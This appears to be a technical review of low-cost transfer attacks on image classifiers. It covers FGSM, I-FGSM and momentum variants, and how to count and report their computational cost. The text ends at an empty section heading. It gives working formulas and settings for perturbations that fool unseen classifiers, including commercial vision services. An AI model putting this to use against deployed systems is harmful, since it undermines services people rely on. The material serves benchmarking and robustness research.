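# Low-cost transfer attacks on neural image classifiers

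## What a transfer attack is and why it works

A transfer attack fools an image classifier that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker downloads a different classifier whose weights are public and finds a faint change to a picture that makes this stand-in misclassify it. The attacker then shows the changed picture to the target classifier. The target often misclassifies it too, even if the two networks differ in design and were trained on different pictures. Researchers first reported the effect in 2013. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts more than a hundred attacks published since then that build on it. The most demanding of these need hundreds of times as much computation per picture as the least demanding.

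Here, a classifier is a neural network f that takes the pixel values of an image x and assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of classes. Its label for x is the class with the highest probability. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient ∇ₓL, whose entry for each pixel value is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. This pair of passes, for one image and one network, is called a gradient evaluation and is the basic unit for measuring an attack's computation.

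An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Most papers in this literature set ε to 16 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, went no higher than 16 because people see a change of that size as faint noise, if they notice it at all. The attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model and uses them to attack a victim model, whose weights and gradients the attacker cannot see. An attack's success rate is the share of its adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim outputs a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

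In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim and can compute gradients on it. Without that access, an attacker can use a query-based attack or a transfer attack. A query-based attack sends the victim a long series of test images and builds the perturbation from its answers, which may be confidence scores or bare labels. A transfer attack sends no test images. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, acknowledge that query-based attacks are more powerful but find transfer attacks appealing for their stealth and low cost. An attacker may also combine the two by using queries to train a surrogate and then attacking by transfer, which Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, class as a query-based attack.

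### One signed step or many small ones

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and found them by slow numerical optimisation. For each image they searched for the smallest change that would push it into a chosen wrong class, running a general-purpose optimiser again and again. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

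x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the whole budget in the direction that would increase the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within the budget could raise it further. Computing this change takes a single gradient evaluation.

A real loss surface bends, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to what happens 16 levels away. In their physical-world paper Kurakin and colleagues cut the step into small pieces and recomputed the gradient after each one. Iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM (their own name for it was the basic iterative method), starts from x₀ = x and repeats this update T times:

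xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Clip moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. With a step size of α = ε/T, the T steps can change a pixel by at most ε in total. The attack requires T gradient evaluations. At ε = 16, the rule in the 2016 paper gives 20 steps of one level each, but ten steps is now common. Most later attacks modify this loop, for instance by adding momentum from earlier steps.

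### The early evidence

Szegedy and colleagues also fed each network's adversarial examples to other networks. Their main tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Examples made on one small network caused an even smaller one to make errors 20.3% of the time, while random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on separate parts of the data.

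Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) were the first to try a transfer attack on a commercial service, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They had a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind label synthetic images, trained a surrogate on those labels, and used the surrogate to make adversarial examples. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then measured transfer between different kinds of model. A decision tree, which has no gradient to follow, misclassified 87.42% of the examples made on a logistic regression. A deep network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which model they were made on.

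In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that is harder to classify than handwritten digits. They built examples on each of five networks in turn. The other four networks labelled only 5% to 39% of these examples correctly, though the average distortion, about 23 levels, was larger than the limit usually used today. When targeted examples were built on a single surrogate, a different network assigned them the chosen class at most 4% of the time. Only attacks on several surrogates at once did much better.

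### Why partial agreement is enough

A toy victim model has four inputs and a linear score with weights (3, −2, 1, 1). A higher score moves the model closer to the wrong answer. The attacker does not know these weights but has a surrogate model with weights (2, −3, −0.5, 1). The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so FGSM moves each input by ε in the direction given by the sign of the matching surrogate weight.

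| Input | Victim's weight | Surrogate's weight | Change to the input | Effect on the victim's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +ε | +3ε |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | −ε | +2ε |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −ε | −ε |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | +ε | +ε |
| Total | | | | +5ε |

An attacker who knew the victim's weights would get all four signs right and raise the score by 7ε. An attacker using the surrogate gets the third sign wrong but still raises the score by 5ε. If the label flips once the score has risen by 0.35, the attacker needs ε = 0.05 with the victim's weights and ε = 0.07 with the surrogate. Choosing the signs at random would, on average, leave the score unchanged.

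Goodfellow and colleagues say that, in general, the change must have a positive dot product with the gradient of the victim's loss, and ε must be large enough. They also argue that the effect grows with the number of inputs, because each one adds to it while ε stays the same. An attacker with full knowledge can move a linear score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight size, so the shift can be large for a photograph, which has many inputs.

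On MNIST, real surrogates do agree with real victims in this way. Papernot and colleagues compared the gradient signs of their surrogates with those of the victim using a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed agreement departs from chance. The test statistic was at least 61,403 for the surrogates and 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. Agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digit is.

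On ImageNet, however, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular, which they took as evidence against the linear explanation. But an attack can still transfer to some extent between linear models with nearly perpendicular gradients. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose that all the victim's weights have the same size m and that the surrogate has 51% of the signs right. The cosine of the angle between the two sign patterns is then only 0.02, yet the attack moves the score by about 3,010εm. Random signs would typically move it by about 390εm, and would be as likely to lower it as to raise it. Still, 3,010εm is only 2% of the change possible with full knowledge of the victim's weights, so the four-weight example overstates how well real surrogates work.

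Liu and colleagues emphasize the boundaries between classes more. For one photograph, they plotted the region that each of the five networks labels correctly, using the gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction as the axes. The five regions had nearly the same boundaries and were narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. A single photograph is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the transfer rates.

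*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a further objection to the linear account, which assumes that an image and its FGSM example lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. The paper measured the function along the line between them and found that they lie on different pieces, and that the FGSM direction is more non-linear than a random one. The linear model still explains well why imperfect agreement can be enough, but it is a poor description of how the network behaves between the original image and the altered one, which matters as soon as the attacker takes more than one step.

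### Overfitting to the surrogate

Ten gradient evaluations ought to beat one, and on the surrogate they do. On other networks the order reverses. The cleanest current figures come from Wang and colleagues, who ran their untargeted attacks in a common setting:

- 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, resized to 224 × 224 pixels
- a budget of ε = 16/255, on pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1
- ten steps of 1.6/255 for iterative attacks
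- ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate unless they specify another

Each attack was scored against eight networks with standard training and against five defences. Four of the networks are convolutional and four are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The defences include a network trained on adversarial examples and DiffPure, which cleans an image before classification.

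| Success rate (%) on | FGSM, 1 gradient evaluation | I-FGSM, 10 gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| DiffPure | 15.8 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 13 | 30.3 | 27.7 |
| Average without ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 21.7 |

FGSM, the single-step attack, has a higher success rate than I-FGSM on all twelve victims other than the surrogate. The published averages understate this lead because they include the white-box result on the surrogate, ResNet-50, which is one of the eight standard networks. Without that result, FGSM's average lead grows from 2.6 points to 7.0. Every average in this benchmark that uses ResNet-50 as surrogate needs the same correction. Among the defences, the adversarially trained network misclassifies 40.0% of the FGSM examples and 39.7%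 of the I-FGSM ones. These rates are so similar that they may consist largely of ordinary mistakes, since the success rate counts any wrong label, including one that the victim would have given to the untouched image.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that a single-step attack transferred better than iterative ones between two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random initial weights. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for I-FGSM and 13% for an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class. The paper suggests that iterative methods "tend to overfit to specific network parameters", but doesn't explore this further. If so, the first step moves the image in a direction that raises the loss on many networks, while later steps exploit details of the surrogate's loss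 surface that other networks don't share.

Part of their gap comes from how they count, since the rate excludes examples that fail on the first copy and FGSM has more of those. Over all examples, the two rates are 52% and 51%. However, Wang and colleagues count every example and still find a clear gap.

Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial systems. They attacked four cloud platforms, including Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition, and single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. Their results also suggest a cause other than overfitting. With the cap per pixel held fixed, perturbations with a larger L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) transferred better. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, which is the largest overall change the budget permits, while the steps of I-FGSM can cancel one another. It is hard to tell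 from these figures how much of FGSM's lead comes from size alone. Either way, extra gradient evaluations improve transfer only if something keeps the later steps from overfitting to one network.

### Why defenders care about cost

Defenders generate adversarial examples in bulk to test how robust a model is and for adversarial training, which mixes such examples into the training data. In their large-scale study, Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of every batch with one-step examples, on 50 machines for about 150,000 training steps. That comes to more than a hundred million examples, and an attack using 20 gradient evaluations per example would have needed more than two billion evaluations. However, at ε = 16 the trained network kept 73.9% accuracy against one-step examples but only 1.5% against the iterative least-likely-class attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) offers an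 explanation. One-step training can end in a degenerate solution where a linear approximation of the loss is no longer reliable, which weakens the one-step attack because it depends on that approximation.

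## How the cost of an attack is counted and reported

Ten-step I-FGSM on one surrogate needs ten gradient evaluations per image. Many later attacks keep the ten steps but compute several gradients at each, or compute them on several surrogates. If every step does the same work, the number of gradient evaluations per image is

G = T × N × S

where T is the number of steps, N is the number of gradients per step on each surrogate, and S is the number of surrogates. If the work varies from step to step, G is the sum over the steps.

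This product covers only the gradients that the attacker computes afresh for every image. Over a job of M images, the whole cost per image is

C = G·c + Q·q + (O + H)/M

Here c is the cost of one gradient evaluation and the work around it, such as transforming the image first. Q is the number of queries to the victim, and q is the cost of each. O is the one-off cost, such as that of training a surrogate, and H is the cost of tuning the attack's settings. Costs can be measured in seconds, money or arithmetic operations, as long as every term uses the same unit. An attacker who downloads a surrogate and copies the settings from a paper incurs only the first term, the cost of gradient evaluations. The second term, the cost of queries, matters most for a query-based attack. The third, the one-off cost, can be much larger than the others for an attack that trains its own surrogates.

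### Counting five attacks

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compares its attack, NCS, with eight others. The settings make a good exercise because the counts range from 10 to more than 3,000 on a single surrogate. The paper counts backpropagations, which equals the number of gradient evaluations if each backward pass has its own forward pass.

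| Attack | Gradients per image | Result | Count by Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (I-FGSM with momentum) | 10 × 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance tuning, 20 samples | 10 × (20 + 1) | 210 | 200 |
| NCS, 20 samples | 10 × 20 | 200 | 200 |
| PGN, 20 samples | 10 × 20 × 2 | 400 | 400 |
| RAP | 100 × 1 + 300 × (10 + 1) | 3,400 | 3,100 |

Momentum costs no gradient evaluations because it reuses gradients from earlier steps, so MI-FGSM needs ten, exactly like I-FGSM.

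Variance tuning corrects the gradient at the current image with gradients at random neighbours. Wang and colleagues write the correction as the average gradient over the neighbours minus the gradient at the image itself. If both terms come from the current step, the image's own gradient cancels out and each step needs only 20 evaluations. But *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the correction as coming from the previous step. Nothing cancels then, so each step needs 21 evaluations, or 210 over 10 steps. The neighbours sampled at the last step would never be used, so code could skip them and need only 190. The difference is too small to change any ranking, but the count still depends on details that a one-line description leaves out.

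NCS moves the image towards regions where the loss is high and varies little. At each step it samples 20 points, shifts each one using stored gradients, and computes one new gradient there. Its objective subtracts λ times the standard deviation σ of the 20 losses from their mean J̄, so the gradient at each point depends on the losses at all the others. That might seem to call for more passes, but the dependence reduces to a single weight per point:

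∇ᵢ ∝ [1 − λ(Jᵢ − J̄)/σ] · ∇J(xᵢ)

The attacker can run the 20 passes first and apply the weights afterwards, so the count of 200 stands.

PGN penalises the length of the gradient near the image. Differentiating that penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so PGN approximates them using the difference between gradients at two nearby points, which takes less computation. With two gradients for each of 20 samples at each of ten steps, the attack computes 400 gradients.

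RAP searches for the small change to the image that most weakens the attack, then updates the image with that change in place. Qiu and colleagues ran it for 400 steps and switched the search on after step 100, with ten search steps inside each remaining step. The first 100 steps need one gradient each. The other 300 need eleven each, ten for the search and one to update the image, for a total of 3,400 gradients. Their figure of 3,100 fits a count that omits the update gradient in those 300 steps. They also give 2,500 for RAP's original settings, which matches the same count with eight search steps.

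The NCS paper helpfully publishes two gradient counts for each attack, one for the attack's original settings and one for the settings used in the paper. In its experiments, RAP had more search steps than in its original settings, and EMI, another sampling attack, had 200 evaluations instead of 110. Readers can therefore rule out that NCS won because its rivals had too little computation. The counts also show that an attack's success is only loosely related to how much computation it uses. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning fooled Inception-v4 on 75.2% of images, while RAP fooled it on 74.2% and used about sixteen times as many gradients.

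### Arithmetic, seconds and memory

A count of gradient evaluations follows from the algorithm alone, so anyone can check it without the same hardware. But the count doesn't reflect how much computation each evaluation takes, which varies with the network and the image size. A forward pass through ResNet-50 on a 224 × 224 image takes about 4 billion multiply-and-add operations, and one through VGG-16 takes about 15 billion. In a convolutional network, the number of operations also grows with the number of pixels, so it is about 1.8 times as high for the 299 × 299 images in the NCS experiments as for the 224 × 224 images in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

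Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) corrects for both. It also includes forward passes that have no backward pass, which a count of backpropagations misses. An attack needs gradients only for the image, not for the network's weights, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as its forward pass. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. However, a FLOP count is a poor guide to how long an attack takes, because a graphics processor (GPU) processes a large batch of images much faster than the same images one at a time, although the arithmetic is identical.

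Timings by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Block Stretch and Shrink*, show how much this matters. The paper studies attacks that average the gradient over many randomly transformed copies of the image. A 2026 revision renames the paper's method FRO and times it against five other attacks, with every attack using the same number of copies per step.

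| Attack | Seconds per image, 10 copies | Seconds per image, 101 copies | Peak memory (MB), 10 copies | Peak memory (MB), 101 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | 0.21 | 1.85 | 2,198 | 5,660 |
| SIA | 0.26 | 2.11 | 2,200 | 5,662 |
| CWT | 0.35 | 3.08 | 2,214 | 5,740 |
| OPS | 0.96 | 9.50 | 1,860 | 1,892 |
| DeCoWA | 2.42 | 24.0 | 2,154 | 2,154 |
| SID | 3.73 | 39.52 | 1,856 | 1,868 |

With 101 copies and ten steps, each attack nominally makes 1,010 gradient evaluations, yet SID takes 21 times as long as FRO. Much of the difference comes from how the code processes the copies. FRO, SIA and CWT run all the copies through the network together. The released code for OPS, DeCoWA and SID processes them largely one after another, which takes longer but needs hardly any more memory for 101 copies than for ten. For FRO, each additional copy adds about 38 MB of memory on average.

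Serial code cannot fully explain the differences in running time, because SID is four times slower than OPS even though both stay below 1,900 MB. SID's transformations may take longer to compute, or the attack may compute further gradients while choosing them, which a count of copies would not include. These timings compare six pieces of software, so they are useful to someone who plans to run that software unchanged. They are weak evidence that SID inherently needs more computation than FRO, since a programmer could rewrite the serial code to run in batches.

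Peak memory determines whether an attack can run on a given card, and even a fast attack can need a lot of it. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed seven attacks that use several surrogates, on an RTX 4090 with 20 images per batch. AdaEA took 0.10 seconds per image but used 22.1 GB of memory, which they attribute to the gradient information it stores. SMER took 0.70 seconds per image and used 6.1 GB. Of the two, only SMER would run on a 16 GB card at that batch size.

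Timings can also show work that a gradient count leaves out. NAMEA, the attack by Zou and colleagues, takes ten steps with 16 inner rounds each, and every round computes two gradients on one of four surrogates, for a total of 320 gradient evaluations. An attack that simply averages the four surrogates' outputs needs 40 if it also takes ten steps. By this count NAMEA does 8 times as much work, but its measured time is about 30 times as long (0.91 seconds versus 0.03). Some of the gap must come from the rest of NAMEA's inner loop, which builds a map of the image regions the surrogate relies on and rescales gradients inside the network. Building the map requires an additional partial backward pass.

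### Costs paid before the first image

CSA, a competing method to NAMEA, attacks many versions of each surrogate, saved at different points in its training. Public model collections usually offer only the finished network, so the attacker has to retrain the surrogates and save these versions along the way. Zou and colleagues put this one-off preparation at about 69.6 hours for each of four surrogates. Each surrogate took 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with about 20 minutes of training per epoch plus 21.8 minutes to compute the gap between training and validation accuracy. Computing this gap therefore took more than half of the preparation time.

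Once the 28 saved versions exist, CSA needs 0.51 seconds per image. A table of seconds per image would rank it ahead of NAMEA at 0.91. But the four training runs add up to 278 hours, or about a million seconds:

- Over the 1,000 images of a typical test set, training adds roughly 1,000 seconds to each image.
- CSA becomes cheaper than NAMEA overall only after about 2.5 million images.
- Training falls to half of CSA's total cost per image only after about 2 million images.

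Zou and colleagues reported the training time in brackets beside the 0.51 seconds. Without it, readers could not have known from the table that CSA takes more than a few minutes to run on 1,000 images.

One-off work, such as training a surrogate, counts toward an attack's total only if the attacker has to do it. Most attackers download a ResNet-50 that someone else spent many hours training, and they don't have to repeat that work. CSA is the only attack charged for training time because its attacker has to train the surrogates. If someone published CSA's 28 saved versions, attackers would only have to download them, and the ranking by seconds per image would be the right one for most users. A good report therefore states which files are already public.

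The computation used for tuning can also go unreported. Qiu and colleagues chose four settings of NCS, including the size of the neighbourhood and the number of samples, based on success rates on six black-box models. Each trial with 20 samples takes 200,000 gradient evaluations for 1,000 images, so a search over 20 combinations of settings would take four million. Liu, Ye and colleagues likewise tuned six settings of their attack with 30 copies per step, so each trial on their 1,000 images takes 300,000 evaluations.

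An attacker who uses the published values avoids this tuning. An attacker with an unusual victim may need to tune again, either by testing on a set of local models or by querying the victim. Querying the victim makes Q positive and gives up the main advantage of a transfer attack.

### Cheaper than what?

Claims that an attack needs little computation are nearly always comparisons, and the abstract often doesn't state the baseline. Qiu and colleagues write that NCS beats the best earlier method with half the computation. That method is PGN, which uses 400 gradient evaluations to NCS's 200. They also write that shifting each sampled point requires no additional computation, relative to an attack that already computes gradients at 20 random points per step. Working out the shifts from fresh gradients would have doubled the count to 400, and NCS avoids this by reusing old ones. This takes a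 little memory, since the gradients from two earlier steps at 20 points occupy about 43 MB for an image of 299 × 299 pixels. Both claims are correct, but NCS also needs 20 times as many gradient evaluations as MI-FGSM.

Liu, Ye and colleagues say FRO adds limited overhead, and their timings support this when it is compared with attacks that use the same number of copies. But an attack with 101 copies needs 101 times as many gradient evaluations as MI-FGSM. Zou and colleagues call NAMEA's running time comparable to that of SMER, the strongest earlier attack in most of their tests, although the two times, 0.91 and 0.70 seconds, differ by 30%.

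Some claims cover a whole family of attacks whose members need very different amounts of computation. Zhang and colleagues write that input transformations help reduce computation. That holds for attacks that randomly resize the image once per step, and for those that blur the gradient with a fixed kernel instead of averaging over many shifted copies, because neither adds a gradient evaluation. It doesn't hold for attacks that average the gradient over several rescaled copies, since each copy needs its own forward and backward pass.

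"Negligible" is the hardest term to define, because the same addition can be trivial for one base attack and large for another. One extra gradient per step adds ten evaluations per image, which is 5% more for an attack that already uses 200 but doubles the number for I-FGSM. Under a stricter definition, a variant has negligible overhead if it adds no gradient evaluations to its base attack, only arithmetic that takes little compute. Momentum meets this definition, but variance tuning does not. NCS meets it if the base attack is random sampling at 20 points but not if it is I-FGSM, so the author still has to name the base attack.

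### Capping the calls

A benchmark can set the same limit on computation for every attack, rather than running each one as its inventors intended and reporting afterwards how much it used. Cinà, Rony and colleagues did this for white-box attacks in *AttackBench* (2025). They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and ImageNet.

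A limit on the number of iterations was considered first and rejected. An iteration may take one forward and one backward pass, but some attacks restart several times and others search for good settings as they run. A limit on iterations would favor the attacks that do the most computation in each one.

AttackBench puts a wrapper around the network to record every forward and backward pass for each image. When an attack exceeds its limit on passes, the wrapper stops it and keeps the best adversarial example found so far. Many published implementations instead return the final image, even if an earlier one was better. Because the wrapper is separate from the attack, nobody has to modify the attack's code or trust its author's count. Cinà and colleagues call these passes "queries", but they go to a network that the attacker holds, not to a remote victim.

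To score an attack, they plot the share of images that the network still classifies correctly against the size of the perturbation, and measure the area A under the curve. A strong attack makes the curve fall early, so its area is small. They then build an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found. The score, called local optimality, is

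(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the network's accuracy on clean images, A* is the area for the ideal attack, and ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the ideal attack fools the network on every image. Suppose that ρ = 0.95 and ε₀ = 2.5, so that ρ·ε₀ is 2.375. If the ideal attack leaves an area of 0.875 and a real one leaves 1.175, the real attack scores 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the ideal on every image scores 1. The final ranking uses the average over several networks.

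Only a few implementations outperformed the rest. Cinà and colleagues also found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and they uncovered five programming errors. Comparing transfer attacks by running whatever code is available may therefore be misleading, as the timings of SID and OPS already suggested.

The scores measure how small a perturbation an attack needs to fool the network under attack, so they don't measure transfer. But the same wrapper, placed around a surrogate, would count the gradient evaluations of any transfer attack, including RAP's missing 300. It could also stop each attack at a common limit before the experimenter tests its images on the victims.

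A single limit on evaluations would also distort the comparison, however. With RAP's settings as above, the first 100 steps use one evaluation each and later steps use 11 each, so under a limit of 200, RAP would complete only nine steps with its search switched on. It would score badly because of its slow schedule, even if a shorter one would have worked well. Testing at several limits, and letting each attack adapt its settings to them, would be fairer.

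Wang and colleagues' benchmark of transfer attacks fixes only the number of steps, at ten for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. An attack that computes 20 gradients per step therefore needs 200 gradient evaluations per image if it is untargeted and 6,000 if it is targeted. The results for gradient-based attacks include success rates but not the number of gradients computed. MI-FGSM averages 38.3% and variance tuning 52.7%, but variance tuning needs about 21 times as many gradients if it uses the usual 20 neighbours. To judge whether the extra 14.4 points justify the extra computation, readers have to work out how many gradients each attack uses and compare variance tuning with other attacks that use the same number.

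### What to report

A sound cost report contains:

- the number of gradient evaluations per image, broken down into steps, gradients per step and surrogates, with any passes that are forward only or partial listed separately
- the same count for the base attack and for every rival, beside the success rates
- the surrogate networks and the image size
- seconds per image and peak memory together, with the GPU, the batch size, the code version and whether copies run in parallel
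- one-off costs in hours, with a note of which trained models are already public
- the number of victim queries, the number of settings tried during tuning, and the models used to choose among them
- a named baseline, with its own count, for every claim that an attack is cheap

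## Changing the update step without extra gradients

Ten-step I-FGSM computes ten gradients and keeps only the sign of each entry. Several later attacks compute the same number of gradients but add them up, take them at slightly different points, or turn them into pixel changes by another rule. The extra work is arithmetic on the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. Even sorting all of them takes only a few million operations, less than a thousandth of the operations in one forward and backward pass through ResNet-50. These variants therefore add negligible overhead to I-FGSM, and the open question is how much they improve transfer.

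### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total g, which starts at zero:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

This is MI-FGSM. The term ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. The size of the raw gradient varies a lot from step to step, so the attack divides by this sum to give each new gradient equal weight. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep after each step. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and at the usual setting of μ = 1 earlier gradients keep their full weight.

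Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1, 2 and −1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, so the value ends where it began. MI-FGSM uses the running totals, which are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so it moves the value up four times.

Dong and colleagues argue that I-FGSM climbs greedily into the nearest local maximum of the surrogate's loss, which other networks may not share. MI-FGSM's running total of gradients carries the image past small peaks and keeps its direction steady. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 22.8% of images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Both iterative attacks fooled the surrogate every time. MI-FGSM also won the untargeted and targeted attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

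Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, tested for this steadiness directly. The raw gradients of different steps had a cosine similarity near zero, while the accumulated gradients were much more similar. This is weaker support than it seems, because consecutive running totals share most of their terms. Even if the gradients were all perpendicular and equally long, the totals after t and t + 1 steps would have a cosine similarity of √(t/(t+1)), which is 0.71 for t = 1 and 0.95 for t = 10.

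Some of the benefit may come from the size of the change, which Mao and colleagues linked to better transfer. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) measured the average L2 norm of the noise each attack adds. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it was 46.1 for MI-FGSM and 20.2 for I-FGSM, as expected if fewer of MI-FGSM's steps cancel out. But size can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM makes even larger changes and still averages 28.7% over the twelve victims other than the surrogate in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM.

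Momentum's advantage over I-FGSM also depends on the number of steps. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, attacked 10,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16 as the surrogate. At ten steps, MI-FGSM averaged 55.6% and I-FGSM 36.1%, a gap of 19.5 points. With each attack at its best setting, the averages were 56.7% and 51.6%, a gap of 5.1 points. I-FGSM transfers worse as steps are added, so much of momentum's benefit at ten steps comes from undoing the harm that the later steps cause. I-FGSM's best setting probably also needs fewer gradients than the ten-step attack.

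### Looking ahead

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, compare making an adversarial example to training a network. The pixel changes correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data and the victim to the test data. Poor transfer is then a case of poor generalisation, and a better optimiser might help with it. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes, MI-FGSM uses the classic heavy-ball form of momentum. Lin and colleagues tried Nesterov's accelerated gradient instead, and called the result NI-FGSM. It first jumps ahead in the accumulated direction,

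x′ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

and then computes the gradient at x′ₜ. The rest of the update is the same as in MI-FGSM. There is still one gradient per step, because the attack never computes the gradient at xₜ. If the accumulated direction is about to carry the image over a peak, the gradient at the look-ahead point can correct the course one step sooner.

As written, the NI-FGSM formula barely looks ahead. The absolute values of each scaled gradient's entries sum to 1, so after nine steps those of g sum to at most 9. With 150,528 inputs and a step of 1.6 levels, the average jump is therefore at most about 0.0001 of a level. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the sum would make the jump comparable to one or more ordinary steps. This choice affects NI-FGSM but not MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of g.

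NI-FGSM has a small and fairly consistent lead over MI-FGSM. It is ahead by 1.7 points in the 2026 benchmark and by 1.8 in the VGG-16 tests of Zhang, Yao and Wang. Wang, Chen and colleagues found a lead of 0.5 to 3.5 points, depending on the surrogate. In the benchmark, the lead comes mostly from networks that resemble the surrogate. Success on VGG-16 rises from 57.9% to 66.5%, while success against each defence changes by at most 0.8 points.

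### Warming up the momentum

Since g starts at zero, the first few steps of MI-FGSM are based on very few gradients. Wang, Chen and colleagues proposed GI-FGSM, which accumulates gradients in g before the attack begins. It takes five warm-up steps at ten times the usual step size, so each could use the whole budget of 16 levels. It then returns to the original image, keeps the accumulated g, and takes ten ordinary steps.

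GI-FGSM's warm-up brings its total to 15 gradient evaluations, 50% more than MI-FGSM. In the 2026 benchmark, GI-FGSM averages 44.7% and MI-FGSM 38.3%, and both averages include the surrogate.

An attacker could also use the five additional gradients to take more steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing GI-FGSM with a 15-step MI-FGSM that took five large steps and then ten small ones. Both attacks used Inception-v3 as the source model and transformed the image at each step. The 15-step attack had an average success rate of 68.1%, compared with 81.3% for GI-FGSM. However, the same MI-FGSM with ten ordinary steps scored 73.2% elsewhere in the paper, so the large steps lowered the success rate and made the 15-step attack a weak baseline.

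The VGG-16 tests give a fairer comparison. Zhang, Yao and Wang tried 1 to 20 steps, and MI-FGSM reached 56.7% at its best setting, while GI-FGSM reached 60.7% with the default ten main steps. Using five gradients for the warm-up therefore worked better than using them for more steps. The warm-up barely helped other attacks, and NI-FGSM fell from 57.4% to 56.9%. Wang, Chen and colleagues found gains of 2.4 to 7.2 points for NI-FGSM on other surrogates, so the benefit seems to depend on the network. Replacing the five warm-up steps with five random points around the image worked better than the warm-up for every attack tested, and raised MI-FGSM to 64.4%.

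The warm-up does very well against methods that need many more gradients. In the tests with transformed images, each step needed gradients on five rescaled copies, so GI-FGSM used 75 evaluations, about a fourteenth of the 1,050 that variance tuning would need with the usual 20 neighbours. GI-FGSM's average success rate over four surrogates was 85.5%, compared with 83.6% for variance tuning. These averages include attacks on the surrogates themselves.

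### Passing the excess to neighbouring pixels

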